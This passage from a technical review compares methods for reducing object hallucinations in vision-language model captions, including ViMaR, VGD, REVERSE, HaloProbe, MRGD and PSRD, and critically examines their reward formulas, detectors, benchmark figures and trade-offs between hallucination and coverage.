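ViMaR (Value-guided Inference with Margin-based Reward) keeps VisVM's temporal-difference learning but changes the search and the reward. VisVM scores every candidate for each sentence, whereas in ViMaR's first stage the base model writes 30 complete captions, six at each of five temperatures, and the value model picks the best. In the second stage, the base model proposes sentences only for parts of the image that the caption misses or describes poorly, and the value model again chooses among them.

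Deria and colleagues write in the main text that the second stage replaces poorly supported sentences, but in their pseudocode it only adds new ones, so a hallucination from the first stage would stay in the caption. They also give no precise procedure for finding the missing or poorly described parts. Additions can be repetitive. One published caption of a living room describes the curtains, moves on to other things, and then has a second entry for curtains.

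The new reward is meant to penalise sentences with little support in the image. If δ is the CLIP similarity and τ = 0.16 is the margin, the published formula is

r = δ if δ ≥ τ, and r = τ − δ otherwise

Deria and colleagues describe the second case as a negative penalty that grows with the distance from the margin, but τ − δ is positive. Reversing the sign gives what they describe:

| CLIP similarity δ | Reward as published | Reward as described |
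|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.11 |

The published formula gives a higher reward to a sentence that has almost nothing to do with the image than to one just below the margin. The formula is probably a misprint, but if the training code contains it too, the penalty for the worst sentences shrinks as they become less related to the image.

Even with the right sign, the penalty may have little effect on typical hallucinations. Deria and colleagues set the margin so that about 17% of the training sentences fall below it. A sentence that correctly mentions a dog but invents a cat would probably still score above the 0.16 margin, so the penalty would mostly discourage vague text.

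ViMaR also trains on more data: 732,000 sentence pairs from about 23,000 COCO images, including the dataset's own captions as well as generated ones. The results for LLaVA-Next-7B on COCO and MMHal-Bench were:

| Method | CHAIR (COCO) | Response-level rate (COCO) | Answers with hallucinations (MMHal-Bench) | Time per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.9% | 32.4% | 52% | 62 s |
| Best of 30 captions, chosen by GPT-4o | 5.2% | 27.1% | 45% | 668 s |
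| VisVM | 4.6% | 26.2% | 39% | 462 s |
| ViMaR | 4.1% | 23.1% | 35% | 108 s |

On these figures, ViMaR is 4.3 times as fast as VisVM and hallucinates less. Human judges preferred ViMaR's captions to VisVM's in 64.0% of 300 comparisons. GPT-4o preferred ViMaR's captions in 49.3% of cases, but the share of ties is not stated.

ViMaR's speed-up is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Choosing the best of 30 captions took 668 seconds. ViMaR took only 108 seconds, even though its first stage also generates 30 captions at the same temperatures and a second stage follows. GPT-4o's selection of the best caption is unlikely to explain the nine-minute difference. ViMaR may have generated fewer captions in the timed runs or produced more of them in parallel. Deria and colleagues write that all methods used the same number of decoding calls, but also that ViMaR had a smaller budget.

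The hallucination rates are not a direct comparison either. Deria and colleagues probably copied the rates for every method except ViMaR from Wang, Yang and colleagues, since the figures match exactly even though the two studies describe random samples from different editions of COCO. ViMaR also differs from VisVM in its reward, training data and search, so the results cannot show which change helped.

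Retraining LLaVA-Next-7B on ViMaR's captions lowered its response-level hallucination rate on COCO to 20.8%, compared with 22.6% for VisVM's captions. The average gain on the seven general benchmarks was about 7.8% with ViMaR's captions and 5.5% with VisVM's. ViMaR's training set had 23,240 captions and VisVM's had 9,215, which may explain part of the difference.

Deria and colleagues also applied the value model trained on LLaVA-Next-7B's captions to LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Scores rose from 58.8 to 60.5 on MM-Vet and from 81.7 to 84.8 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test. They present this as guidance during decoding, but the results appear in a table of models retrained on different captions. A multiple-choice answer also gives a search very little text to improve. In the NeurIPS 2025 version, they extend the claim to Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

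If the transfer holds up, there would be no need to train a separate value model for each base model. How well a sentence matches the image doesn't depend on which model wrote it, but its likely continuation does. If a value model works equally well with a different base model, much of its success may therefore come from judging the current sentence rather than predicting what follows. That would be consistent with the small difference between CLIP's and VisVM's choices of opening sentence.

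## Detectors that read the model's internal states: VGD and HaloProbe

A detector reads the base model's internal states while the model writes, unlike CLIP, PaliGemma and the value models, which score the text from outside the model. The base model computes these states anyway, so each check adds little computation, but the detector needs access to them, and each base model usually needs its own detector. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector in Verifier-Guided Decoding (VGD), which checks each object as the model names it and rewrites the text if the object looks like a hallucination.

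### How attention changes when an object is missing

The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, 1,024 in total. For every token the model processes, each head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and everything before it, including the image vectors. The weights set how much information the head takes from each position. Many heads put much of their weight on the first token of the input, a start marker with no content. Researchers call this token a sink because it absorbs weight that a head does not use elsewhere.

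The model tends to put less weight on the image when it hallucinates an object, but it does not consistently put more on the sink. Yang and colleagues found that hallucinations raise the weight on the sink in 455 heads and lower it in the other 569, so the average over all heads hardly changes.

To find out why, they took 180 correctly named objects, covering all 80 COCO categories, and masked each object in its image while keeping the caption the same. For comparison, they also masked an area of the same size elsewhere in the image. In one late head, masking the object lowered the weight on the image from 0.264 to 0.206 and raised the weight on the sink from 0.488 to 0.534. In a middle-layer head, the weight on the image stayed the same, while the weight on the sink fell by 0.127 and nearly all of that shifted to the object's name and the words just before it.

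The formula for the weights explains how both can happen. Each position j gets a matching score zⱼ, and

weight on the sink = exp(z_sink) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

In the first head, the hidden object no longer matches anything in the image, so the image terms in the denominator shrink and the sink's share grows, though its own score barely changes. In the second, the text terms grow and the sink's score falls. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model relying on language when it lacks visual evidence, which lets it continue fluently. These are only two of 1,024 heads, and each changed in the expected direction in four of five data splits.

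### From attention to a risk score

For each object mention, VGD collects the weight on the image and on the sink from every head. It adds three measures of output confidence: the object token's log-probability, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and the entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally probable. This gives 2 × 1,024 + 3 = 2,051 features. A logistic regression combines them into a risk:

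r = σ(w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + b)

Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features, and each weight w can be positive or negative. Suppose a hallucination moves the sink weight from 0.50 to 0.55 in one head and from 0.50 to 0.45 in another. The average stays at 0.50, but setting w to +1 for the first head and −1 for the second makes the combined value rise from 0 to 0.10.

The training labels come from applying the CHAIR tool to just over 4,000 object mentions in LLaVA-1.5's own captions, with no judgments from people or the model itself. With about half as many features as examples, a regression can easily fit chance patterns, so Yang and colleagues penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero.

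They report accuracy as AUROC, which here is the share of pairs of one hallucinated and one correct mention in which the hallucinated mention has the higher risk. If three hallucinated mentions have risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four correct ones have 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the hallucinated mention has the higher risk in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. AUROC requires no threshold and does not depend on how common hallucinations are.

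| Signal, LLaVA-1.5-7B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sink attention, averaged over heads | 0.504 |
| Output confidence | 0.704 |
| The object's category and position in the caption | 0.794 |
| Image attention, averaged over heads | 0.811 |
| Best single head | 0.826 |
| Best single layer | 0.897 |
| All features with signed weights | 0.935 |

Output confidence detects hallucinations poorly because a word can be probable for purely linguistic reasons, as "fork" is after "broccoli". The choice of penalty also matters a great deal. With the same features but a standard penalty on squared weights, AUROC was only 0.892. Across six configurations of LLaVA, Qwen, InstructBLIP and Shikra models, each with its own detector, AUROC ranged from 0.927 to 0.939.

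### Rolling back and regenerating

Suppose the model has written "A dog lies on a sofa with a cat" and there is no cat. VGD then proceeds as follows:

1. A noun recogniser finds "cat" as soon as the word is complete, checking for multi-word names such as "traffic light" first.
2. The detector computes the risk r. If r is at or below the threshold τ, the model continues as usual.
3. If r is higher, VGD cuts the key-value cache back to just before "cat". This cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, so nothing before the object needs recomputing.
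4. VGD blocks "cat" and its synonyms, since the model might otherwise write "kitten".
5. Greedy decoding resumes after "with a" and might now produce "cushion". VGD allows at most 40 rollbacks per caption.

PSRD rewrites a whole phrase, whereas VGD keeps the words before the object. Keeping them saves work, but words such as "with a" already commit the model to naming something.

The user sets τ by choosing what share of correct mentions to accept in the calibration data. The main setting accepts 90%, and a stricter one accepts 70%. If the risks of correct and hallucinated mentions followed bell curves of equal width, the 90% setting would catch about 80% of hallucinations at VGD's AUROC of 0.935, compared with 30% for output confidence alone. If 15 of 100 mentions were hallucinated, VGD would flag about 12 of them along with 8 or 9 correct mentions, so roughly four in ten rollbacks would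 be false alarms.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unguided | VGD, 90% setting | VGD, 70% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR (COCO) | 15.4% | 9.7% | 4.6% |
| Response-level rate (COCO) | 50.0% | 34.8% | 13.4% |
| Words per caption (COCO) | 101.2 | 101.8 | 104.5 |
| CHAIR (AMBER) | 7.8% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Response-level rate (AMBER) | 36.4% | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Coverage (AMBER) | 51.0% | 50.8% | 38.2% |

At the 90% setting, VGD cuts CHAIR on AMBER by 44% with almost no loss of coverage, even though it should reject about a tenth of the correct mentions. The model probably makes up for these by naming other real objects in the rewritten text. The stricter setting reduces hallucinations much further but lowers coverage by a quarter. The unguided scores are identical to those in an earlier paper on another method, REVERSE. Yang and colleagues apparently took them from there, so the comparison may not be exact.

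If the detector catches 80% of hallucinations, CHAIR on COCO should fall to about 4%, but it falls only to 9.7%. Either the actual risk scores overlap more than bell curves would, or the model often replaces one absent object with another that the detector accepts. Yang and colleagues note that correctly flagging a hallucination helps only if the new text is faithful.

A poor detector can do harm. When output confidence alone triggered the rollbacks, CHAIR on AMBER rose to 8.5%. Replacing the squared penalty with the absolute one raised coverage from 47.0% to 50.8%, although both versions should accept 90% of correct mentions. The squared version probably rejected more correct mentions on new images than in calibration.

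VGD also costs more coverage with other base models:

| AMBER | CHAIR without and with VGD (90%) | Coverage without and with VGD (90%) | Response-level rate without and with VGD (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.4% → 1.9% | 68.4% → 55.6% | 44.3% → 10.2% |
| Shikra-7B | 11.4% → 4.3% | 51.1% → 47.4% | 47.9% → 17.6% |

Qwen2-VL's captions mention almost a fifth fewer of the objects in the image, even though their average length on COCO barely changes, from 86.4 to 86.1 words. Moving to the stricter 70% setting is a bad choice for this model because it lowers coverage to 40.4% and improves CHAIR by only 0.1 points.

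Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA's version of the detector, unchanged, on unfamiliar images, using all 4,500 validation images of NoCaps. The share of captions naming an object that annotators had confirmed as absent fell from 8.90% to 7.89%. This 11% relative reduction is statistically reliable but much smaller than the 30% reduction in the response-level rate on COCO. Captions in this test averaged only 12 words, which leaves less room for the late errors common in long descriptions. The CIDEr score, which measures caption quality by similarity to human captions, fell slightly, from 103.9 to 101.6. VCD lowered it to 69.0 and made hallucinations more frequent. At the 70% setting, VGD reduced the share of captions with a confirmed absent object to 5.04%, but CIDEr dropped to 86.4.

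VGD left 85% of the NoCaps captions unchanged at the 90% setting. In the timing test, VGD took 2.73 seconds per caption, compared with 1.69 for greedy decoding.

### REVERSE: a generator that flags its own errors

*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces REVERSE, which also rolls back and regenerates but has no separate detector. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator itself to put a marker at the start of each important phrase and a "confident" or "unconfident" marker at the end. The training set has 1.3 million samples with about 2.9 million wrong answers, which they made by altering correct ones with simple rules and GPT-4o-mini. The training loss skips the words inside wrong phrases, so the model learns to flag those phrases without learning to write them.

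During generation, REVERSE monitors the probability of the "unconfident" marker. This probability is low even for most hallucinations, so the threshold is only 0.003. When the probability exceeds the threshold, REVERSE returns to the last "confident" marker and samples again at a higher temperature, with a hint in the prompt about the suspicious phrase. If several attempts fail, it goes back to the last sentence boundary. If that also fails, it stops retrying and tells the user that a possible hallucination remains. REVERSE does not block words, because Wu and colleagues found that this often banned harmless ones such as "a" and "the". VGD avoids that problem by blocking only object names.

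For LLaVA-1.5-7B, REVERSE lowered CHAIR on AMBER from 7.8% to 6.0% and raised coverage from 51.0% to 52.2%. A threshold of 0.0003 lowered CHAIR to 4.0% but also cut coverage to 26.9%. VGD's strict setting has lower CHAIR and higher coverage than REVERSE at this threshold. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, REVERSE lowered CHAIR on AMBER only from 7.7% to 7.5%. REVERSE needs far more training than VGD's regression and changes the model's weights, but it can flag any kind of phrase, while VGD only checks objects.

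### HaloProbe: separating attention from position

A detector can look accurate for the wrong reason. Hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, and attention to the image falls as the caption grows, so low attention may indicate only that a word is late. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, examined captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B for 5,000 COCO images. Averaged over heads and middle layers, correct objects received more image attention than hallucinated ones. But at most positions in the caption, hallucinated objects received as much or more. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and invented numbers show how it arises:

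| | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects (80% early, 20% late) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects (20% early, 80% late) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Repetition has a similar effect, because the model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it repeats it, and correct objects are more likely to be repeated. Among first mentions alone, the gap in attention between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappears.

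Individual heads are more informative than their average. VGD's detector, which reads each head separately, still had an AUROC of 0.882 when Yang and colleagues compared only mentions with matching categories and positions. HaloProbe also reads each head separately. Its main network takes 4,102 features, most of them averages and entropies of the strongest image attention in each head, at the object token and the next token.

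HaloProbe estimates two probabilities that an object is correct. The first, f, comes from the main network. Zohrabi and colleagues train it on data in which correct and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and repetition count, so that these caption statistics alone cannot give the answer. The second, g, comes from a tiny network that sees only position and repetition and learns from the natural mix. Bayes' rule combines them:

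p(correct) = f · g / [f · g + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

Suppose the internal signals are weak evidence against an object, with f = 0.30. Early in the caption, where 95% of objects are correct, the result is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035) = 0.89, and HaloProbe classes the object as correct. Late in the caption, where 60% are correct, the result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39, and HaloProbe classes it as hallucinated.

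HaloProbe's AUROC is 0.935 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same as VGD's, though the two were tested on different images. Caption statistics alone give 0.817, and attention and confidence alone give 0.921, so these internal signals account for most of the performance. HaloProbe classifies 90.0% of objects correctly, but labeling every object as not hallucinated would be right about 84% of the time.

The benefit of the Bayesian separation is less clear. On test data balanced by position, the main network's AUROC was 0.877 with balanced training and 0.876 without. Zohrabi and colleagues also built a harder test that reverses the usual pattern, with hallucinations at positions 10 to 30 and correct objects at positions 110 to 130. HaloProbe's accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for ordinary training. The separation helps in this extreme case, but HaloProbe still misclassified nearly four in ten objects,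 which would make it a poor guide for decoding.

### Choosing text with HaloProbe

HaloProbe does not change the base model's computations. Zohrabi and colleagues found that changing attention weights directly, as several other methods do, can damage the text. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, the longest repeated stretch grew from an average of 3.2 tokens to 7.0, and one description of a meal ended up repeating "rice pilaf" over and over.

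Instead, HaloProbe guides a search. The base model samples five continuations of up to 20 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. The program keeps the one with the lowest

S = (n_hal + p_hal) − 0.1 · (n_corr + p_corr)

where n_hal and n_corr are the numbers of objects that HaloProbe classes as hallucinated and correct, and p_hal and p_corr are the sums of its confidences in those decisions. At equal confidence, one hallucinated object outweighs nine correct ones and ties with ten. Zohrabi and colleagues call this beam search, but only one continuation survives each step, as in MRGD.

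They compared it with ordinary beam search on 500 COCO images:

| Base model | CHAIR without and with HaloProbe | Response-level rate without and with HaloProbe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.6% → 7.2% | 52.0% → 25.2% |
| Shikra | 13.6% → 5.8% | 44.2% → 19.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 10.5% → 4.1% | 31.6% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9% → 4.9% | 25.8% → 15.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.5% → 5.2% | 34.6% → 15.0% |

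The results for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 are encouraging because VCD, applied at every token, made recent versions of both models hallucinate more often. Zohrabi and colleagues report F1 instead of coverage, and F1 for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 74.6% to 76.1%. If precision is 100% minus CHAIR, this implies that coverage fell by about two points.

HaloProbe can also mark objects in a finished caption that are likely hallucinated, for GPT-5 to delete. On LLaVA-1.5's greedy captions, this lowered the response-level rate from 51.6% to 17.6%, further than the search did. F1 stayed at about 75%, but by the same calculation coverage fell by about five points, because correct objects that are deleted aren't replaced.

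### How much detectors rely on position

At Princeton, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested how well a word's position alone predicts hallucination. They compared it with seven published scores that need no training: two based on output probabilities, two on attention and three on how well a word matches the image vectors. Each test used captions for 5,000 COCO images:

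| Base model | AUROC of word position | AUROC of the best of seven scores |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.802 |

For the two older models, counting words works almost as well as the best score. To test whether the scores depend on position, Chen and colleagues deleted all the sentences before an object and measured how much each score changed. They then replaced those sentences with generic text of similar length, which removes their content but keeps the object's position. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained 93% and 98% of the change in the two attention-based scores, and 67% and about 20% in two of the scores that compare words with image vectors.

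The attention-based scores also kept nearly all their accuracy when Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, so for this model the scores barely measured agreement with the image. Asking for the smallest and least obvious objects first moved hallucinations towards the start of the caption, and the accuracy of both scores fell close to chance. Position mattered less in newer models.

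Chen and colleagues did not test VGD or HaloProbe, which learn separate weights for each head and should be less vulnerable. VGD's result for matched positions supports this, as does the masking experiment, in which attention responded to the image while the caption stayed the same. But neither method has a published test with a blank image or a request to mention small objects first, and HaloProbe's 62.3% on unusual positions suggests that such a request could cause errors. Combining signals may help. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, a regression on position and all seven scores had an AUROC of 0.89, versus 0.83 for position alone, although the attention-based scores added nothing beyond position.

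The labels are another weakness. CHAIR matches words regardless of context, so "a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon" counts as hallucinating people if the park is empty, and the colour orange counts as the fruit. VGD and HaloProbe both learn from CHAIR's labels, and their COCO evaluations also use CHAIR, so a detector gets credit for reproducing these mistakes. AMBER and NoCaps give VGD a more independent test.

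### Other models and other kinds of error

HalluWord, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, tests detectors on individual words and covers more than objects. Six vision-language models answered the same 1,500 questions about images, half of them AI-generated. The questions cover ten categories, including counting, colour, spatial relations and reading text. GPT-6.1-sol and Claude 5.0 Opus independently marked the incorrect words in the answers and agreed completely on 83% of all responses, including those for training. People reviewed the disagreements. Shi and colleagues then trained several kinds of detector on each model's middle-layer hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token.

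These detectors have AUROC values close to those of VGD and HaloProbe, but many of their alarms are false. The following results are for one typical design, with precision calculated from its recall and F1:

| Base model | Share of words that are wrong | AUROC | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.6% | 0.930 | 75% | 63% | 68.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 6.4% | 0.910 | 60% | 49% | 54.1% |

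For GLM-4.6V-Flash, about half of the flagged words are correct. When errors are rare, a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. A rollback method would therefore waste more computation and lose more correct content as base models improve. This may explain VGD's large loss of coverage with Qwen2-VL, although Yang and colleagues do not report precision.

Internal signals also differ between models. In *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026), classifiers predicted hallucinated answers before the model generated any text, with an AUROC of up to 0.93, but the most informative layers and inputs varied between models. To avoid labelling new data for every model, Shi and colleagues trained a detector on LLaVA-1.5 and learned a linear map from each new model's hidden states to LLaVA's. Learning the map requires example responses but no hallucination labels. On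 GLM-4.6V-Flash, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.899, nearly as high as that of GLM's own detector, but F1 dropped from 54.1% to 42.1%. Part of this drop may come from keeping the threshold chosen for LLaVA, which makes mistakes far more often than GLM.

The transfer looked far better on HalLoc, where the errors are artificial. Average F1 was 84.9%, compared with 49% to 54% on HalluWord, depending on which model supplied the labels. The datasets differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to judge detectors by how well they find inserted errors.

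A large outside model is still more accurate than these detectors. Shi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model to mark wrong words, and its F1 averaged 70.1% on the five models whose responses it had trained on. On the same models, the best internal detectors averaged 57.8% and output uncertainty averaged 25.8%. On Qwen3.5-4B, whose responses it had not trained on, the large model scored 64.5% and the detector transferred from LLaVA scored 47.8%.

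Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. Every method that Shi and colleagues compared by category did best on counting and reading text. Answers in HalluWord average about ten words, and in a short answer to "How many cars are there?" the number is the obvious word to suspect. The 27-billion-parameter model scored about 80% in both categories but about 60% on size and shape. VGD and HaloProbe would need labels beyond CHAIR's to guide captions on such details.

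## The methods compared: hallucination, coverage, fluency and speed

PSRD, MRGD, VisVM and VGD differ in where their labels come from, what unit they score and how they use the score. The table shows AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the number before each arrow is the result that the method's own paper reports without guidance. MRGD is run at w = 1, which uses only its hallucination score, and VGD is run at the setting that accepts 90% of correct mentions.

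| | PSRD | MRGD | VisVM | VGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | LLaVA-1.5-7B's judgements of its own phrases | About 31,000 pairs of better and worse responses | CLIP similarity of sentence and image | CHAIR labels for about 4,000 object mentions |
| Scorer | CLIP, roughly 0.4 billion parameters | PaliGemma, 3 billion parameters | Copy of the base model, 7 billion parameters | Regression with 2,051 inputs |
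| Unit scored | Phrase | Sentence, with the text before it | Sentence | Object name |
| Intervention | Rewrites the phrase until one passes | Keeps the best of 30 sentences | Keeps the best of 6 sentences | Goes back, blocks the name and continues |
| CHAIR | 7.8% → 3.9% | 7.6% → 3.4% | – | 7.8% → 4.4% |
| Coverage | 51.0% → 48.2% | 49.3% → 52.4% | 49.7% → 56.1% | 51.0% → 50.8% |
| Response-level hallucination rate | 36.4% → 20.1% | 31.8% → 15.9% | – | 36.4% → 19.1% |
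| Time | 4.0 × M3ID | 10.9 × greedy decoding | 7.5 × greedy decoding | 1.6 × greedy decoding |

Of the three methods with complete results, MRGD scores best on all three measures and probably takes the longest to run. VGD comes close to PSRD's accuracy and seems to need far less time. Wang, Yang and colleagues report only coverage for VisVM on AMBER, so its error rates there are unknown.

### Figures that do not line up

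The times in the last row were measured on different machines, with different software and against different baselines. PSRD's ratio is relative to M3ID and probably corresponds to about eight times the time of greedy decoding. MRGD ran on an A100 with software that generates many candidates in parallel. VisVM's ratio comes from Deria and colleagues, who used an RTX A6000 and the newer LLaVA-Next-7B. VGD ran on an H20. Greedy decoding took 1.35 seconds per caption in the MRGD test, 1.69 in the VGD test and 62 in the VisVM test, so the absolute times are of very little use for comparing the methods.

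The amount of text the base model has to generate depends less on the hardware than measured times do, and would be a better guide to speed on a busy server. MRGD generates about 30 times as much text as greedy decoding, and VisVM about six times as much, though VisVM's seven-billion-parameter scorer also has to process every candidate. PSRD may need only one attempt per phrase, but when many attempts fail, it makes 25 or more times the usual number of passes through the base model. VGD discards little more than the names it rejects.

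Some of VGD's extra time may be avoidable. When Yang and colleagues used VGD to caption NoCaps images, it went back to rewrite only 0.32 times per caption on average. If they timed captions like these, rewriting can explain only a small part of the 61% increase. Most of it would come from reading the attention weights, which fast attention software normally does not store.

The AMBER figures look easier to compare, since the images, the base model and the metrics are the same. But published results for visual contrastive decoding (VCD) with LLaVA-1.5-7B vary widely. The last row is from a study of six decoding methods, *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* by Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026):

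| Source | Unguided response-level rate | VCD response-level rate | VCD coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suo and colleagues | 31.0% | 27.8% | 46.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 36.4% | 36.6% | 50.8% |
| Mañas and colleagues | 31.8% | 42.8% | 51.6% |
| Fazli and colleagues | 31.3% | 44.0% | 51.0% |

The highest and lowest rates for VCD are 16.2 points apart, about as much as PSRD's improvement over the unguided model (16.3 points). VCD helps only in the first row. The prompt may explain some of the variation, since Fazli and colleagues used "Describe this image" and Mañas and colleagues added "in detail". VCD also usually samples its tokens, while most of the unguided figures come from greedy decoding.

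Zhang and colleagues compare the 27.8% with an unguided rate of 36.4% from elsewhere, which makes VCD look more effective than it does in any of the four sources. A gap of one or two points between methods from different publications therefore means little. The change from each method's own baseline is more reliable. By that measure, MRGD reduces the response-level rate by 50%, VGD by 48% and PSRD by 45%.

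### MRGD's place in PSRD's comparison

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues lists MRGD's result for SmolVLM-2 at w = 0.5 as its result for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two are easy to confuse because CHAIR is 4.4% for both base models at that setting. The error makes MRGD look slightly better than it is. Its correct coverage with LLaVA-1.5-7B is 60.8%, not 62.5%, and its response-level hallucination rate is 25.4%, not 21.9%.

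The choice of w matters more. Zhang and colleagues say they used w = 0.5 because it balances the two scores. At that setting, MRGD's captions are much fuller but contain some extra errors, so PSRD has lower hallucination rates but 12.6 points less coverage. Because PSRD has no score for coverage, w = 1 is the closer match, and at that setting MRGD does better on all three measures. The different baselines leave some doubt about the size of MRGD's lead, but Zhang and colleagues cannot conclude from w = 0.5 alone that PSRD hallucinates less than MRGD.

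### Which method is best for which use

CHAIR and coverage together give a rough count of right and wrong objects. If an image contains 100 annotated objects, coverage is the number the caption names correctly, and

wrong objects ≈ coverage × CHAIR / (1 − CHAIR)

This is approximate because AMBER averages CHAIR over captions instead of pooling all mentions.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER | Right objects | Wrong objects |
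|---|---|---|
| Unguided, PSRD and VGD papers | 51.0 | 4.3 |
| PSRD | 48.2 | 2.0 |
| VGD, 90% setting | 50.8 | 2.3 |
| VGD, 70% setting | 38.2 | 1.1 |
| Unguided, MRGD paper | 49.3 | 4.1 |
| MRGD, w = 1 | 52.4 | 1.8 |
| MRGD, w = 0.75 | 56.7 | 1.9 |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 60.8 | 2.8 |
| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 63.8 | 4.4 |

Suppose that one wrong object does as much harm as c right objects do good. If c is below about 1.8, the best setting in the table is MRGD with w = 0.25. The best setting is w = 0.5 for c between 1.8 and 4.4, and w = 0.75 for c between 4.4 and about 24. Above 24, VGD's strict setting is best, because avoiding errors then matters more than keeping many correct details.

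PSRD is not the best choice at any value of c in this calculation. It beats VGD's 90% setting only if a wrong object outweighs about seven right ones. The boundaries would shift in a test with a single baseline, but the ranking depends on the user's needs as well as on the methods.

The ranking changes again when speed is considered. MRGD's AMBER results all use 30 candidates, so its accuracy on AMBER at a speed close to VGD's is unknown. When time is tight, VGD's 90% setting is the obvious choice for LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, VGD needs the base model's attention weights and PSRD needs its logits, while MRGD and VisVM only need to sample continuations of a partial caption.

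### Fewer errors or fewer claims

Fazli and colleagues call it risk suppression when a method lowers its hallucination rate by naming fewer objects. They looked for it in six methods that work during generation. VCD and M3ID are forms of contrastive decoding, AGLA and CAAC adjust attention to the image, and CEI and AFTER change the model's hidden states. None of the six uses a reward model's score to choose or rewrite text. Fazli's group developed CAAC and CEI, so it was partly testing its own methods.

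They applied each method to the seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. For LLaVA-NeXT, they report a correlation between the response-level hallucination rate and coverage of 0.73 on COCO and 0.70 on AMBER. Methods with fewer faulty captions thus tended to mention fewer of the objects in the image. The other four correlations follow from their results:

| Base model | COCO | AMBER |
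|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.79 | 0.20 |

All six correlations are positive, but each is calculated from only seven points (the six methods and the unguided model). For a correlation of 0.73, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.96. Some of the relationship also comes from the response-level rate itself, because it penalises fuller captions. When CHAIR replaces the response-level rate, the correlations for LLaVA-NeXT fall to 0.58 on COCO and 0.49 on AMBER.

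Some individual results fit the idea of risk suppression. CEI lowered LLaVA-1.5's response-level hallucination rate on COCO from 46.6% to 31.0%, but coverage fell from 79.6% to 68.6%. Other results don't fit, such as those for CAAC on AMBER, where the same model's hallucination rate fell from 31.3% to 23.0% while coverage barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.3%. AFTER reduced hallucinations slightly and raised coverage by 2.7 points, an exception that Fazli and colleagues acknowledge.

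Caption length is a poor measure of coverage in such tests. With AFTER, LLaVA-NeXT's COCO captions grew from 173 to 216 tokens but mentioned fewer of the objects in the image.

Fazli and colleagues also used MMStar to test whether fewer hallucinations go along with better general visual understanding. MMStar has 1,500 multiple-choice questions that a model should be unable to answer without the image, with 250 in each of six categories: coarse perception, fine-grained perception, reasoning about particular objects, logic, science and mathematics. They ran each of the six methods on each of the three base models. Overall accuracy rose in five of these 18 cases and fell in 13, with an average loss of 0.6 points. The largest losses were on InstructBLIP, 3.7 points with CEI and 3.5 with VCD.

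Accuracy on fine-grained perception changed most consistently, falling in 14 of 18 cases and by an average of 1.5 points across all 18. Each score is based on 250 questions and has a standard error of about three points, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance. All 18 cases also use the same questions, so they are not independent tests. The results are good evidence that these methods do not improve general visual ability, and weaker evidence that they harm it.

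### The same question for reward-guided decoding

The strongest point in PSRD's favour is that it removes a much larger share of wrong object mentions than of right ones. By the calculation above, wrong mentions fall by 55% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and right ones by 5%. A method that left out mentions at random would reduce both by the same proportion and leave CHAIR unchanged. Coverage rises with InstructBLIP-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. The result is less favourable for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where wrong mentions fall by 48% and right ones by 19%. PSRD is still selective there, but it loses substantial detail.

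MRGD handles this better because it can reward coverage directly. At w = 0.25, it halves CHAIR on COCO without losing any coverage. None of the six methods that Fazli and colleagues tested comes close to this result for LLaVA-1.5.

VisVM raised coverage on AMBER with all four base models and lowered CHAIR on COCO, so its captions do not seem to become more cautious. But the two measurements use different images, and only a CHAIR score on AMBER would show whether the fuller captions there also contain fewer errors.

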